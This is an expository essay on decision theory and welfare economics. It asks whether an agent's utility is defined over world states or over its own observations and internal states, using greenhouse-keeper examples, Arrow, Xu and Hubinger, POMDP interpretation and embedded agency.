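The two preferences agree here because neither keeper's action affects the other's state and because the ranking of the world is *separable*, which means that the better state for one keeper doesn't depend on the state of the other. In the simplest case, the utility of the world is a sum, U = u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the keepers' states. The first keeper can't affect s₂, so she can ignore u₂ when she chooses. For the preferences to agree, u₁ must also rank the states of her greenhouse as she does. Someone who wanted the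 first keeper's greenhouse kept cold to save fuel could have a separable ranking of the world and still disagree with her.

Computer scientists use similar conditions to simplify planning for teams of robots. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, say that two agents have *independent transitions* if

P(s₁′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₂′) = P(s₁′ | s₁, a₁),

and the same holds with the agents swapped. Each agent's next state then depends only on its own present state and action. If the agents' observations are also independent and together reveal the whole state, and the team's reward is a sum of individual rewards, the problem is equivalent to one separate problem for each agent. The general problem is far harder, and no algorithm can solve every large case of it in a reasonable time.

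Even when agents' transitions are independent, their rewards can depend on their states together. In one of Goldman and Zilberstein's examples, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Neither can affect where the other goes, but a square's value to a robot depends on whether the other robot is there. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) describes rovers that work independently and earn a local reward for each experiment, while the team's reward also depends on some experiments that both complete. Suppose each rover can test a rock worth 3 or a rock worth 2, but a second test of the same rock adds only 1. If each rover maximizes its local reward, both test the better rock and the team gets 4. If they split up, the team gets 5.

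The shared boiler example showed that a separable ranking isn't enough either. In another version of the robot example, two robots push the same obstacle from opposite sides, so where each ends up depends on whether the other is pushing.

The two conditions together guarantee agreement, but the preferences can agree without them. If a better boiler reduced the harm of a high draw from 2 to 0.8, drawing high would raise the sum by 0.2, and both kinds of keeper would do it. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) has a graded version of the first condition, in which a number *δ* limits how much other agents can change an agent's transition probabilities. A small *δ* keeps the expected harm small only if the stakes are also limited. If a high draw added one percentage point to the chance of killing orchids worth 1,000, the expected loss would be 10, ten times the keeper's gain in warmth.

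### Tastes, values and the market

The harm that a high draw does to the neighbour is an *externality*, an effect of one person's action on another that the first person doesn't pay for or get paid for. Economists have long worried about the gap that externalities create between what individuals choose and what would be best overall. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow found a similar gap in people's preferences.

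Arrow's *social state* is a world state for a whole society. It describes how much of each good every person has, how much work each person does, how much of each resource goes into each kind of production, and what people do collectively, such as providing city services. Arrow distinguishes a person's *tastes*, which rank social states by her own consumption, from her *values*, which also reflect her general standards, such as a belief in equality or a wish to be richer than other people. In the terms used here, tastes are agent-state preferences and values are world-state preferences.

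A person's tastes and values can conflict. In *Consistency between taste*, a later paper on this distinction, Bob's family is better off employing Anita, who is kind to the children and teaches them some words of a foreign language, than a legal babysitter. His tastes therefore favour a liberal immigration law. But his values, which include his opinions about the law apart from his own position, may favour a strict one.

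Arrow admitted that the line between tastes and values isn't sharp. Enjoying a neighbour's well-kept lawn is nearly the same pleasure as enjoying one's own. He also refused to exclude values that seem to be none of a person's business. Formally, a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land is no different from his dislike of "heathenism in Central Africa", and deciding which should count is itself a value judgement.

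Markets, he argued, respond only to tastes. Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, give an example that fits his lawn well if we call their two goods bread and flowers. The first of two neighbours enjoys the second's flowers 70% as much as her own, while the second enjoys only his own. With *x* for bread and *y* for flowers, and equal weight on the two goods, their utilities are

u₁ = ½ ln x₁ + ½ ln(y₁ + 0.7y₂) and u₂ = ½ ln x₂ + ½ ln y₂.

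Suppose there are two units of each good. In one possible market equilibrium, each neighbour has one unit of bread, the first has 0.46 units of flowers and the second has 1.54. Neither wants to trade any more at the market price. Yet both would gain if the first gave the second 0.1 units of flowers for 0.04 units of bread. The first would lose the enjoyment of only 0.03 units, because she can still see the flowers she gave away. In the market, she treats her neighbour's flowers as fixed, so she thinks that selling 0.1 units means losing the enjoyment of the full 0.1.

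If he enjoyed her flowers as much as she enjoys his, both would make the same mistake to the same degree, and the equilibrium would be efficient. So an externality doesn't always make the market fail. Li and colleagues show that when it does, prices tailored to each person can restore efficiency, but people who used to benefit from their neighbours for free may end up worse off.

Arrow's better-known result concerns rules that turn people's rankings of social states into a consistent ranking for society. Suppose there are at least three states and people may rank them in any order. The rule must respond positively to what people want, and decide between any two states only by how people rank those two. Arrow showed that every such rule either ignores everyone's wishes about some pair of states or makes one person a dictator.

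Assuming that people care only about their own consumption helps society rank states only if there is a single good. With two goods, a person could rank bundles such as five units of the first and one of the second, four and two, and three and three in any order. With one good, everyone prefers more for herself, and society can rank states by the total. The sum in the boiler game is easy to define because heat is the only good.

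### Caring about others and shopping as if selfish

A shopper in a large market has almost no effect on anyone else, because her purchases barely change prices. The market therefore nearly satisfies the first of the two conditions, and the second determines whether she shops as a selfish person would. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, proved a precise version of this.

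In their model, a consumer can care about what other people consume and also about what they could have afforded. Write *x* and *x*′ for two bundles of goods she might buy, and *z* and *z*′ for two situations that everyone else might be in. Her preferences are separable if, for all of these,

(x, z) ≿ (x′, z) if and only if (x, z′) ≿ (x′, z′).

If an agent's ranking of her own bundles (x) doesn't depend on how other people are doing (z), her utility function has the form V(m(x), z), where *V* increases with *m*. The function *m*, her *internal utility*, measures how well off she is apart from any comparison with others.

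Dufwenberg and colleagues say that a consumer behaves "as if classical" if her purchases depend only on prices and her income. They prove that, under standard technical assumptions, she does so exactly when her preferences are separable. Separable preferences are enough because her purchases don't change *z*, and for any fixed *z* she does best by making m(x) as large as possible, as a selfish person with the same internal utility would. If every consumer's preferences are separable, the market has the same equilibria as if everyone were selfish.

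A woman who values her own internal utility plus half of her neighbour's satisfies the condition. She may be generous, but buying pears instead of apples does nothing for her neighbour, so she chooses between them as a selfish woman would. The condition fails for someone who wants new clothes because her friends are well dressed, since how she divides her money between clothes and food depends on what they wear. The result also requires a person to want more for herself, other things equal. Someone so uneasy about being richer than her neighbours that she would rather have less might leave money unspent.

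The model lets consumers choose what to buy, but not whether to give money away. A gift changes someone else's circumstances, so an altruist who can donate has an option that a selfish person would never take. *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (2007), an earlier paper by two of the same five authors, Heidhues and Riedel, describes other limits. It finds that caring about others does affect demand when there are public goods, which many people can use at once, and that people with social preferences typically don't act as if selfish under uncertainty.

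The problem with uncertainty is that separability for certain outcomes doesn't guarantee separability for gambles. Suppose a keeper with her own boiler dislikes inequality, and values a result at her own number minus half the difference between it and her neighbour's. For certain outcomes she always prefers a higher number for herself. But offer her a choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 2 or 7:

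| Neighbour has | Value of a certain 4 | Value of an even chance of 2 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | (1 + 5.5) ÷ 2 = 3.25 |
| 0 | 2 | (1 + 3.5) ÷ 2 = 2.25 |

A selfish keeper would take the gamble in both cases, since it is worth 4.5 to her, but this keeper takes it only if her neighbour has nothing. A keeper who adds a fixed fraction of her neighbour's number to her own doesn't have this problem, because that fraction adds the same amount to her total whatever she chooses.

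### Efficiency

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, market equilibria among selfish people are Pareto efficient. Separability keeps the equilibria the same when people care about each other. These equilibria are still efficient if we judge by internal utilities, but often not if we judge by everything people care about. *Existence of Equilibria in Large Competitive Markets* (2025) draws a similar distinction in a model where consumers rank everyone's choices. Each consumer's ranking of her own options, given what the others do, is enough to show that an equilibrium exists, but judging whether everyone could do better requires the full ranking.

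A three-person example adapted from Dufwenberg and colleagues shows how efficiency can fail. Two rich people have one unit of a good each, and a poor person has none. Each rich person values a unit of her own at 1 and a unit in the poor person's hands at 2/3. (The 2009 version of their paper has each rich person value the other's holding instead of her own. That looks like a slip, since each would then want to give everything to the other.)

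Neither rich person gives anything, because she would lose 1 and gain only 2/3. But if both gave, each would lose 1 and gain 4/3, and the poor person would have two units. The dilemma exists because both care about the poor person. If they cared only about their own holdings, keeping them would be efficient. A gift from one also benefits the other, who wants the poor person to have more, and this benefit is an externality like the neighbour's flowers. World-state preferences therefore remove conflicts like the boiler's only if people rank states of the world the same way, as the two keepers who care about the sum do.

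*Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) argues that caring about others leads to inefficiency only when people's actions also affect each other, through the rules of the game or because they draw on the same limited resources. In the example, each rich person's welfare depends on whether the other gives.

The second welfare theorem says, roughly, that when people are selfish, the market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Dufwenberg and colleagues extend it to people who care about each other's internal utility, provided that any increase in society's resources can be divided so that everyone gains, a condition they call *social monotonicity*.

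To show why they need it, they describe a "hateful society" of two people, each of whom values his own internal utility minus twice the other's. Raising both internal utilities by 1 makes each person worse off by 1. Throwing away everything they own is Pareto efficient, because any consumption makes at least one of them worse off. This outcome can't be a market equilibrium, since each person buys as much as he can.

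### Other people's private states

If someone ranks states of the world by how well everyone is doing, her preference depends on facts she can't check. For example, the second keeper may be miserable even though the greenhouse is warm. One might object that if nobody else can observe the keeper's feelings, it makes no sense to include them in a world state and rank by them.

Being unobserved isn't a problem in itself. Alice could donate to save people she would never meet, and Goldman and Zilberstein's robots can plan to meet although they can't see each other. A keeper can average over her neighbour's possible moods.

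A more radical objector might say that claims about unobservable states are meaningless. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), a lecture on welfare economics, traces this attitude to the logical positivists of the 1920s, who held that only claims verifiable by observation have meaning. It quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that every assumption "either places restrictions on our empirical data or is meaningless". The lecture calls applying such ideas to welfare unreflective and harmful. They are certainly hard to apply consistently, since a mother's hope that her silent son is happy plainly has meaning, even though she can't observe his happiness.

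A better version of the objection is about scale. If we multiply all the second keeper's numbers in the boiler game by 0.4, she makes the same choices as before, even between gambles, so we can't tell from her behaviour which numbers are right. But a high draw by the first keeper now lowers the second keeper's number by 0.8 instead of 2, and ranking outcomes by the sum favours drawing high. The sum therefore depends on how we weigh one person's private states against another's, which their choices for themselves don't reveal. Dufwenberg and colleagues raise the same difficulty with Adam, who envies Eve when she is better off than he is. We can't say when his envy should begin without a way to compare their internal utilities.

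They suggest replacing Eve's private state with something observable. Adam could envy her whenever he would rather have her goods than his own. But suppose Eve has more money and spends it on apples, while Adam is allergic to apples and buys pears. He doesn't want her apples, but he may envy her for being able to buy more pears than he can. We can represent this by comparing budgets instead of goods:

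m̃(B) = the highest value of m(x) among the bundles *x* that budget *B* can buy,

where *m* is Adam's own internal utility. If pears cost $1 each, Adam has $6 and Eve has $10, he compares his six pears with the ten he could have had with her money. He needs to know nothing about how much she enjoys her apples.

Describing a preference about other people in terms of their budgets makes it easier to apply, but it also changes what the preference is about. The description works for someone who wants every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not they use it, but not for someone who wants Eve to be happy, because Eve could have plenty of money and still be grieving.

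Asking her is the obvious remedy for that kind of preference, but it may fail if the keepers don't share a goal. Goldman and Zilberstein find that when agents with a shared goal can communicate directly, exchanging observations is enough for the best joint control. But if the first keeper ranks by the sum and the second cares only about her own greenhouse, the second gains by saying that a high draw next door leaves her worse off by 2 when the true figure is 0.8. The first keeper then draws low out of concern for her, while the second draws high.

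## Can behaviour show which kind of preference an agent has?

The second keeper had a reason to lie about how much a high draw next door hurt her, so the first keeper might learn more by watching what she does. But Xu and Hubinger argue that we usually can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether its utility function is over states of the environment, observations or internal states. In this section, "agent state" means an observation or an internal state, such as a memory.

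Their example is a woman called Alice (not the Alice who donates to a malaria charity). She refuses to enter a perfect simulation, won't take drugs to feel better, and would give her life for someone she loves. She seems to care about the world, but her behaviour has other possible explanations. She might refuse the simulation because she cares only about her observations and intensely dislikes the observation of entering one. She might avoid drugs because she cares only about her internal states and hates the state of having decided to take them. Even her self-sacrifice fits a preference over internal states and actions, if she puts an immense value on saving the person whenever she believes that person is in danger.

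These explanations work only if Alice puts a large negative value on seeing herself enter the simulation. Suppose a day of ordinary observations is worth 6 to her, a day of simulated ones is worth 10, and the simulation lasts 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Entering would gain her 4 × 10,000 = 40,000, so she stays out only if the sight of herself entering is worth less than −40,000. If the simulation lasted twice as long, it would have to be worth less than −80,000. If Alice cares about the world instead, her refusal can be explained without giving the entrance a special value.

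The explanations also work only if Alice's own states record what she is doing. That is why the keeper could prefer the heater to the tape by valuing whole histories, but not by valuing tonight's reading.

### Behaviour that rules out a preference

Xu and Hubinger give some exceptions. Suppose the world consists of a single switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone, and the agent always flips it. If it preferred the switch to be in one position, it would stop flipping once the switch was in that position. So its utility function isn't purely about the state of the switch.

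This assumes that the value the agent places on each state doesn't change from step to step. In their framework, utility can depend on the time, so the agent might want the switch on at odd-numbered steps and off at even-numbered ones. If the switch is off at step 0, this agent also flips it every time. We could identify this agent by starting the switch at "on", because it would then leave the switch alone at first.

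A similar argument applies to internal states. Suppose an agent keeps going from calm to curious to bored and back to calm, although it could have stayed in any of these states. If it valued only its internal states, it would have stopped at the best of the three. And an agent that chooses different actions at different times from the same set of options can't be valuing actions alone.

Xu and Hubinger also claim that repeated loops of internal states and actions rule out a preference over the two together. This seems mistaken, because if an agent always takes the same action in the same internal state, we can assign a value of 1 to that action in that state and 0 to every other action. Going round the loop is then the agent's best option. They use this construction themselves elsewhere in the same work.

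A commenter objected more generally that a utility function that is zero everywhere makes every action optimal. The agent that flips the switch might not care about anything, and then flipping is as good as leaving the switch alone. One sequence of choices therefore can't rule out any of the types. Knowing all the policies the agent considers optimal would help, because an agent that finds *only* flipping acceptable can't have a utility of zero everywhere.

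The reply concedes the point and adds the assumption that no two courses of events have the same utility. It suggests that this is plausible for a complex utility function over a small domain, such as observations or actions, but probably not for a simple one over world states. The room keeper, for example, is indifferent between any two winters with the same number of warm nights. So the assumption is least plausible for the simple world-state preferences we most want to identify.

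### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

One might hope that a theorem about rational choice would settle what a utility function is about. The best-known candidate is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It starts with a set of outcomes and an agent that ranks lotteries over them, and it requires the ranking to meet four conditions:

- *completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
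- *transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- *continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B;
- *independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

If an agent's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, there is a utility function over the outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. But someone has to choose the set of outcomes first. It could contain states of the world at one moment, whole courses of events, or the agent's own histories.

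In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo shows that whether behaviour looks coherent can depend on what counts as an outcome. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, her preferences are circular, and she has paid $150 to end up where she started. If the outcomes are whole journeys, she may simply like round trips. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires utility to be defined over states instead of sequences of events.

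We also can't simply rule out preferences over courses of events, because ordinary people have them. In one of Ngo's examples, an author wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No single year need contain enough evidence to show whether she succeeded, since records can be lost or falsified. (He later doubted that his formal definitions were useful, but stood by his broad argument.)

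Even if the outcomes are momentary states, the traveller doesn't return to exactly the same one. She is older, may be sunburned, and remembers the trip. Memory also weakens the exception for loops of internal states, because an agent that remembers going round the loop hasn't returned to its original internal state. The exception probably applies only to agents with very little memory, like the memory keeper, who can remember only "warm" or "cold".

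Revealed preference theory in economics, which defines preferences by choices, has the same problem. In an example from *Objects of revealed preference*, someone takes an apple instead of a banana. She may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for a friend, or like taking whatever is on the left. If we describe her options in enough detail to allow for all these motives, she never faces the same option twice, and we can't infer anything from her choices. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they get, but we can't assume that here, because what the agent cares about is what we are trying to find out.

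Kosoy's work on rewards showed that every policy is optimal for at least one utility function over whole histories. Rohin Shah used the same fact to argue that maximizing some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the theorem's conditions and goals.

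We can have good reasons to expect such a connection. An animal that wasted its energy running in circles would leave fewer descendants, so evolution favours animals that act as if they care about results. But this argument relies on where the agent came from, not on the theorem. It also leaves open whether the agent cares about food or about the taste of food.

### Choosing the simplest description

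Xu and Hubinger suggest choosing the type of utility function that describes the behaviour most simply. They compare this to how computer scientists classify *finite automata*, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In a nondeterministic automaton, a symbol can lead to several possible next states. Every such automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent of one with 10 states may need as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. We can call a machine nondeterministic if that gives the shorter description, although its inputs and outputs fit both descriptions.

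By this test, Alice cares about the world. To explain her behaviour by preferences over her observations, we would need to add a special value for entering a simulation, and probably others for being drugged or misled. The room keeper is an even clearer case, since two numbers for the room replaced about 10¹⁸ numbers for a month of histories.

The test is less helpful with a thermostat. It is strained to say that it wants the room to stay at a certain temperature, since it responds only to the small region around its sensor, or that it wants to turn the heat up when its internal state is "low" and down when it is "high". It seems more natural to say that it wants a certain reading, or to be in a certain internal state. Each reading produces exactly one internal state, so these two descriptions are equally simple, and we can't use the test to choose between them.

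Simplicity also depends on how we measure it. Xu and Hubinger assume that a suitable measure exists but say they don't know what it is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, formalize a related choice between describing a system as a "device", by how its inputs lead to its outputs, and as an "agent", by the function it optimizes. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is one or the other from its behaviour alone, and test this on an object moving around a small grid. We could compare a preference about rooms with one about readings in the same way, but the answer would depend on the probabilities we gave them at the start.

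Even with a perfect measure, the simplest description of an agent's behaviour may not describe what happens inside it. The agent that contains only a designer's table of values acts like the room keeper. The simplest description of its behaviour is therefore "it wants a warm room", even though it has no model of a room.

### Locality of goals

Adam Shimi's *Locality of goals* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the thermostat to discuss how complex a system must be before its goals are about anything in particular. A simple thermostat connected to different equipment can control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well, so Dennett thinks it is too generous to say that it has desires about heat. If we give it a camera, a way to find its location, and the ability to reason about what it sees, it will detect being moved to a train, and it will work in fewer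 places. With enough such additions, only one interpretation of its goals is practical, though Dennett says that others always remain possible in principle.

Shimi proposes to measure how *local* a goal is by the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains everything needed to check whether the goal has been achieved. The larger the radius, the less local the goal. "My sensor reads 23" is extremely local, "this room stays at 23 °C" is less so, and "nobody in the world dies of cancer" is hardly local at all. If the model includes time, the ball also extends as far into the past or future as the check requires. Shimi expects systems with very local goals to be more prone to tampering with their inputs.

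Commenters found several problems with this measure. If someone moved the room to another continent, the ball would have to be enormous. A goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as a goal about the entire galaxy. One commenter suggested adding up the sizes of several small balls placed wherever the relevant facts are, which would better distinguish those two goals.

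Distance is also a rough guide to whether a preference is about the world or about the agent's observations. A woman who wants to be free of tumours has a very local goal, but she can't achieve it by changing what she sees. *Locality of goals* starts from a system whose goal we already know, so its measure can describe a preference but can't identify one. Dennett's idea of moving the thermostat is more useful for identifying preferences because it suggests an experiment.

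### Changing the link

Suppose somebody jams the gauge so that it always shows "cold", and tells the keeper. Tonight she has time to turn on the heater or repair the gauge, but not both. As before, the room will be warm with probability 0.8 if the heater is on and 0.3 if it is off. A repaired gauge is right nine times in ten.

| Keeper | Turn on the heater | Repair the gauge | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
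| room keeper | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| gauge keeper | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| switch keeper | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The room keeper turns on the heater and the gauge keeper repairs the gauge, although both would have turned on the heater if the gauge had worked. But the switch keeper, who only wants to have turned the switch on, acts like the room keeper. To tell those two apart, we can reverse the wiring, so that the room is more likely to be warm with the switch off. The room keeper then leaves the switch off, while the switch keeper still turns it on.

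*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The switch keeper doesn't seem to qualify, because no change in the wiring affects what she does. The room keeper and the gauge keeper both qualify, so we can't tell from this definition alone which kind of preference an agent has. We have to change the link and see how the agent responds.

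Behaviour can distinguish the two keepers only if they know about the change. A gauge keeper who doesn't know that the gauge is jammed will turn on the heater and look like a room keeper. Similarly, a lamp held next to a thermostat's sensor makes it switch off the heat in a cold room, but this doesn't prove that the thermostat has preferences only about its readings. A room keeper who saw only the gauge and didn't know about the lamp might do the same.

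The repair also has to be useless for controlling the room. A room keeper who must decide where to put her seedlings may want a working gauge for the information it gives. A keeper who does neither job may care about neither the room nor the gauge, or she may think the work isn't worth the trouble.

If these conditions hold, what the test shows depends on which utility functions we allow. Suppose each function must depend only on tonight's temperature or only on tonight's reading. If the keeper burns costly fuel to run the heater, she can't care only about the reading, which will be "cold" with or without the heater. If she repairs the gauge instead, she can't care only about the temperature. But if we allow other utility functions, she may still have a world-state preference, such as wanting the gauge to be in good order whether or not anyone looks at it. We could check by offering her a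 repair that takes effect only after she has left for good.

If we allow utility functions over full histories, no response can rule out an agent-state preference. If the keeper turns on the heater, we can say that she values the history "gauge jammed, heater on, saw 'cold'" at 0.8 and the histories that follow a repair at 0.3 on average. If she had repaired the gauge instead, we could have chosen other values to explain that.

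The test can still be evidence against a vague claim about histories. Suppose one person predicts that the keeper will turn on the heater because she wants a warm room, and another says only that she values her histories, which makes all three responses equally likely. If she turns on the heater, the odds in favour of the first claim triple. Ten such results in independent tests multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But if the second person calculates the values of the histories from the state of the room, the odds don't change, because both claims always make the same predictions. To choose between those two claims, we need something besides the keeper's responses, such as simplicity.

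### Interpreting a machine as solving a POMDP

Looking inside the agent might help. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know exactly how a machine works and ask when we can consistently describe it as having beliefs and a goal. They contrast this with Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats a system as a rational agent if doing so improves our predictions of its behaviour.

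Their machine has an internal state *m*. At each step it receives an input and moves to a new internal state, possibly at random. Its output depends only on its internal state. To interpret the machine, we choose a POMDP, with its own hidden states and rewards, and a map ψ that assigns a belief about the hidden states to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

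1. After each input that the POMDP allows, the machine's new internal state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule gives.
2. The machine's output must be the best action for its belief: ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where ω gives the output and π* is the optimal policy.

Their example uses a problem from a 1978 paper by Sondik. The machine's internal state is a number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 if this number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If the number is 0, meaning that the hidden state is certainly 2, the machine outputs action 1, which makes both hidden states equally likely. Input 1 then has probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. After input 1, the probability of hidden state 1 should therefore be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's internal state does move to 0.25.

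Their table lists the payoffs as rewards, but the machine's outputs are optimal only if the payoffs are costs. When the machine is certain of hidden state 1, it outputs action 2, which gives 0, although action 1 would give 4 and no later gain could make up the difference. Sondik's paper is about minimizing costs, so the table is probably mislabelled. The example works once we reverse the signs.

The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically. The machine never observes the rewards. Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent, but consistency depends only on the machine, so its model of the world can be completely wrong. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden states.

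A machine can therefore have several interpretations. If we can interpret the keeper as wanting a warm room, we can also interpret her as living in the greenhouse's twin and wanting a cold one. If the machine isn't random, there is always an interpretation in which the "hidden state" is a copy of its own internal state. In this interpretation, the inputs arrive at random, the copy changes exactly as the machine does, and the reward is 1 for the output the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other. The machine's beliefs are then always correct and its outputs are optimal, so by this definition every such machine can count as wanting to act on its memory in just the way it does.

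*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, interprets a system using only its externally observable behaviour. That suits cases where we can't inspect the system's internal state, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the greenhouse and its twin behave the same way.

We could exclude the copied memory by requiring the hidden states to match the machine's real surroundings. Some research on the *free energy principle*, the theory behind active inference, does something similar by deriving the machine's model from the actual dynamics of its environment. But then the model can't be wrong, so the definition excludes agents with false beliefs. Biehl and Virgo keep the model and the environment separate for this reason. A gauge keeper who wrongly thinks her gauge works still has a preference, and an account of what she wants should allow for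 her mistake.

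## What if the agent is part of the world?

Biehl and Virgo look inside a machine but still treat it as separate from the world it has beliefs about. The keeper has mostly been separate from her greenhouse in the same way. But a real keeper is part of the world she acts on. Her body warms the air, she can fall ill or die, and if she were a computer program, someone could copy her.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same kinds of parts. She can think about herself and change herself, and no fixed channels separate her inputs and outputs from everything else. Cartesian models describe agents like Alexei, while researchers in *embedded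 agency* try to work out how an agent like Emmy could reason and choose. Emmy's readings, memories and personal circumstances are all facts about the world, so "agent state" can mean any of them in this section.

### Actions as evidence

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the contrast formally. In a *dualistic* model, the agent affects its environment only through its actions, and the environment otherwise holds no information about the agent. In a *physicalistic* model, the environment has a hidden state *s* that contains facts about the agent that the agent doesn't know. The probability of an action depends on *s* as well as on the history, so an action can change the world and also be evidence about what the world was already like. For example, looking at cat pictures may be a way to procrastinate and also a sign that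 the air in the room is bad.

This undermines the earlier proof about histories, in which the action probabilities cancelled because they depended only on the history. If they also depend on the hidden state, they no longer cancel.

Suppose one keeper in five has a fever she hasn't noticed. Feverish keepers turn the heater on 90% of the time, and healthy ones 50%. The heater raises the chance of a warm room from 0.3 to 0.8. A warm room is worth 1 to the keeper, and a fever is worth −2. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of a fever given the action she is considering. *Causal decision theory* uses the probability she started with, since the heater doesn't cause fevers.

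| Action | Chance of fever given the action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| heater on | 0.310 | 0.8 − 0.621 = 0.179 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| heater off | 0.048 | 0.3 − 0.095 = 0.205 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |

The evidential keeper leaves the heater off, although this does not improve her health. Everitt and colleagues use a similar case, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten.

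Evidential reasoning can also lead a selfish agent to act like an unselfish one. In the shared boiler game, drawing high was always better for a keeper who cared only about her own greenhouse. Now suppose both keepers run the same program, so that the neighbour makes the same choice with probability *p*. By the evidential calculation, drawing low is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and drawing high is worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*, so if *p* is above 3/4, she should draw low, as a keeper who cared about the sum would. A causal decision theorist would reply that her choice doesn't affect the neighbour's, so she should still draw high.

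Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a version of AIXI that reasons evidentially. Its hypotheses, called *universes*, describe the agent together with its surroundings, and it updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts. Choosing to cooperate is then evidence that a similar agent will cooperate too. They prove that an agent that favours simple universes never treats its own behaviour and its surroundings as completely independent. Roughly, this is because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

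A more direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that, even in an environment that returns each action as the next percept, some sequences of actions can keep the agent from ever settling on the right prediction. But an adversary has to choose those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. A standard correction, which makes the predicted probabilities add up to 1, also lets the agent learn any deterministic environment that a computer could run.

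These agents have embedded beliefs, but their preferences are the same as before. Everitt and colleagues assign utility to percepts, and the agents in both 2025 papers maximize rewards that they receive as part of their percepts. Meulemans and colleagues also set aside the possibility that the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy. Including the agent in the world therefore changes what it has to predict without determining its preferences.

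### Finding the agent in each world

If world states include the agent, we can turn any agent-state preference into a world-state preference. Let ℓ(w) be the agent's state in world *w*, and define

u(w) = v(ℓ(w)).

This *u* ranks every action as *v* does. The earlier conversion, which averaged *v* over the readings a room might produce, failed once the keeper could tape her gauge. This one still works because the world state now includes the tape and what she sees. She prefers worlds in which she sees "warm". The same applies to pain, which *Values*, a wiki page on agent foundations, uses as an example. People have preferences about pain, so a world model that represents those preferences must include their internal states.

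The conversion needs a rule ℓ that locates the agent in each world. This is easy in an interpreted system, where each agent has its own entry in the global state, but a world described only as particles has no such entry. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The rule then has to specify which bits make up the agent, and it may find no agent or several.

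Several copies are a problem even if we know the value of each copy's life. Suppose one world contains a single copy of the agent, whose life has value 1, and another contains two copies with lives of value 0.6 each. The second world has the higher total, 1.2, but the first has the higher average. We could also judge a world by its best-off copy, which differs from the average if the copies' lives are unequal:

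| World | Total | Average | Best-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| one copy at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two copies at 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| one copy at 1, one at 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent's original preference doesn't determine which of these rules to use. It was a ranking of the states that one agent might be in, and all three rules give that same ranking whenever there is exactly one copy.

Copying also makes it unclear how to treat probabilities. Suppose a program can take a guaranteed 0.3 or enter a raffle that it wins with probability 0.1. If it wins, its owner replaces it with nine copies, each with a life worth 1. If it loses, there is one copy with a life worth 0. The raffle is worth 0.1 if we average over the copies in each world, which is less than 0.3, and 0.9 if we add up the value of their lives, which is more. We could also use the expected value for a randomly chosen future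 copy. Ten raffles produce, on average, nine winning copies and nine losing ones, so that value is 0.5. But on this view, a program can improve its prospects in a raffle by arranging for someone to copy it if it wins, which seems too easy.

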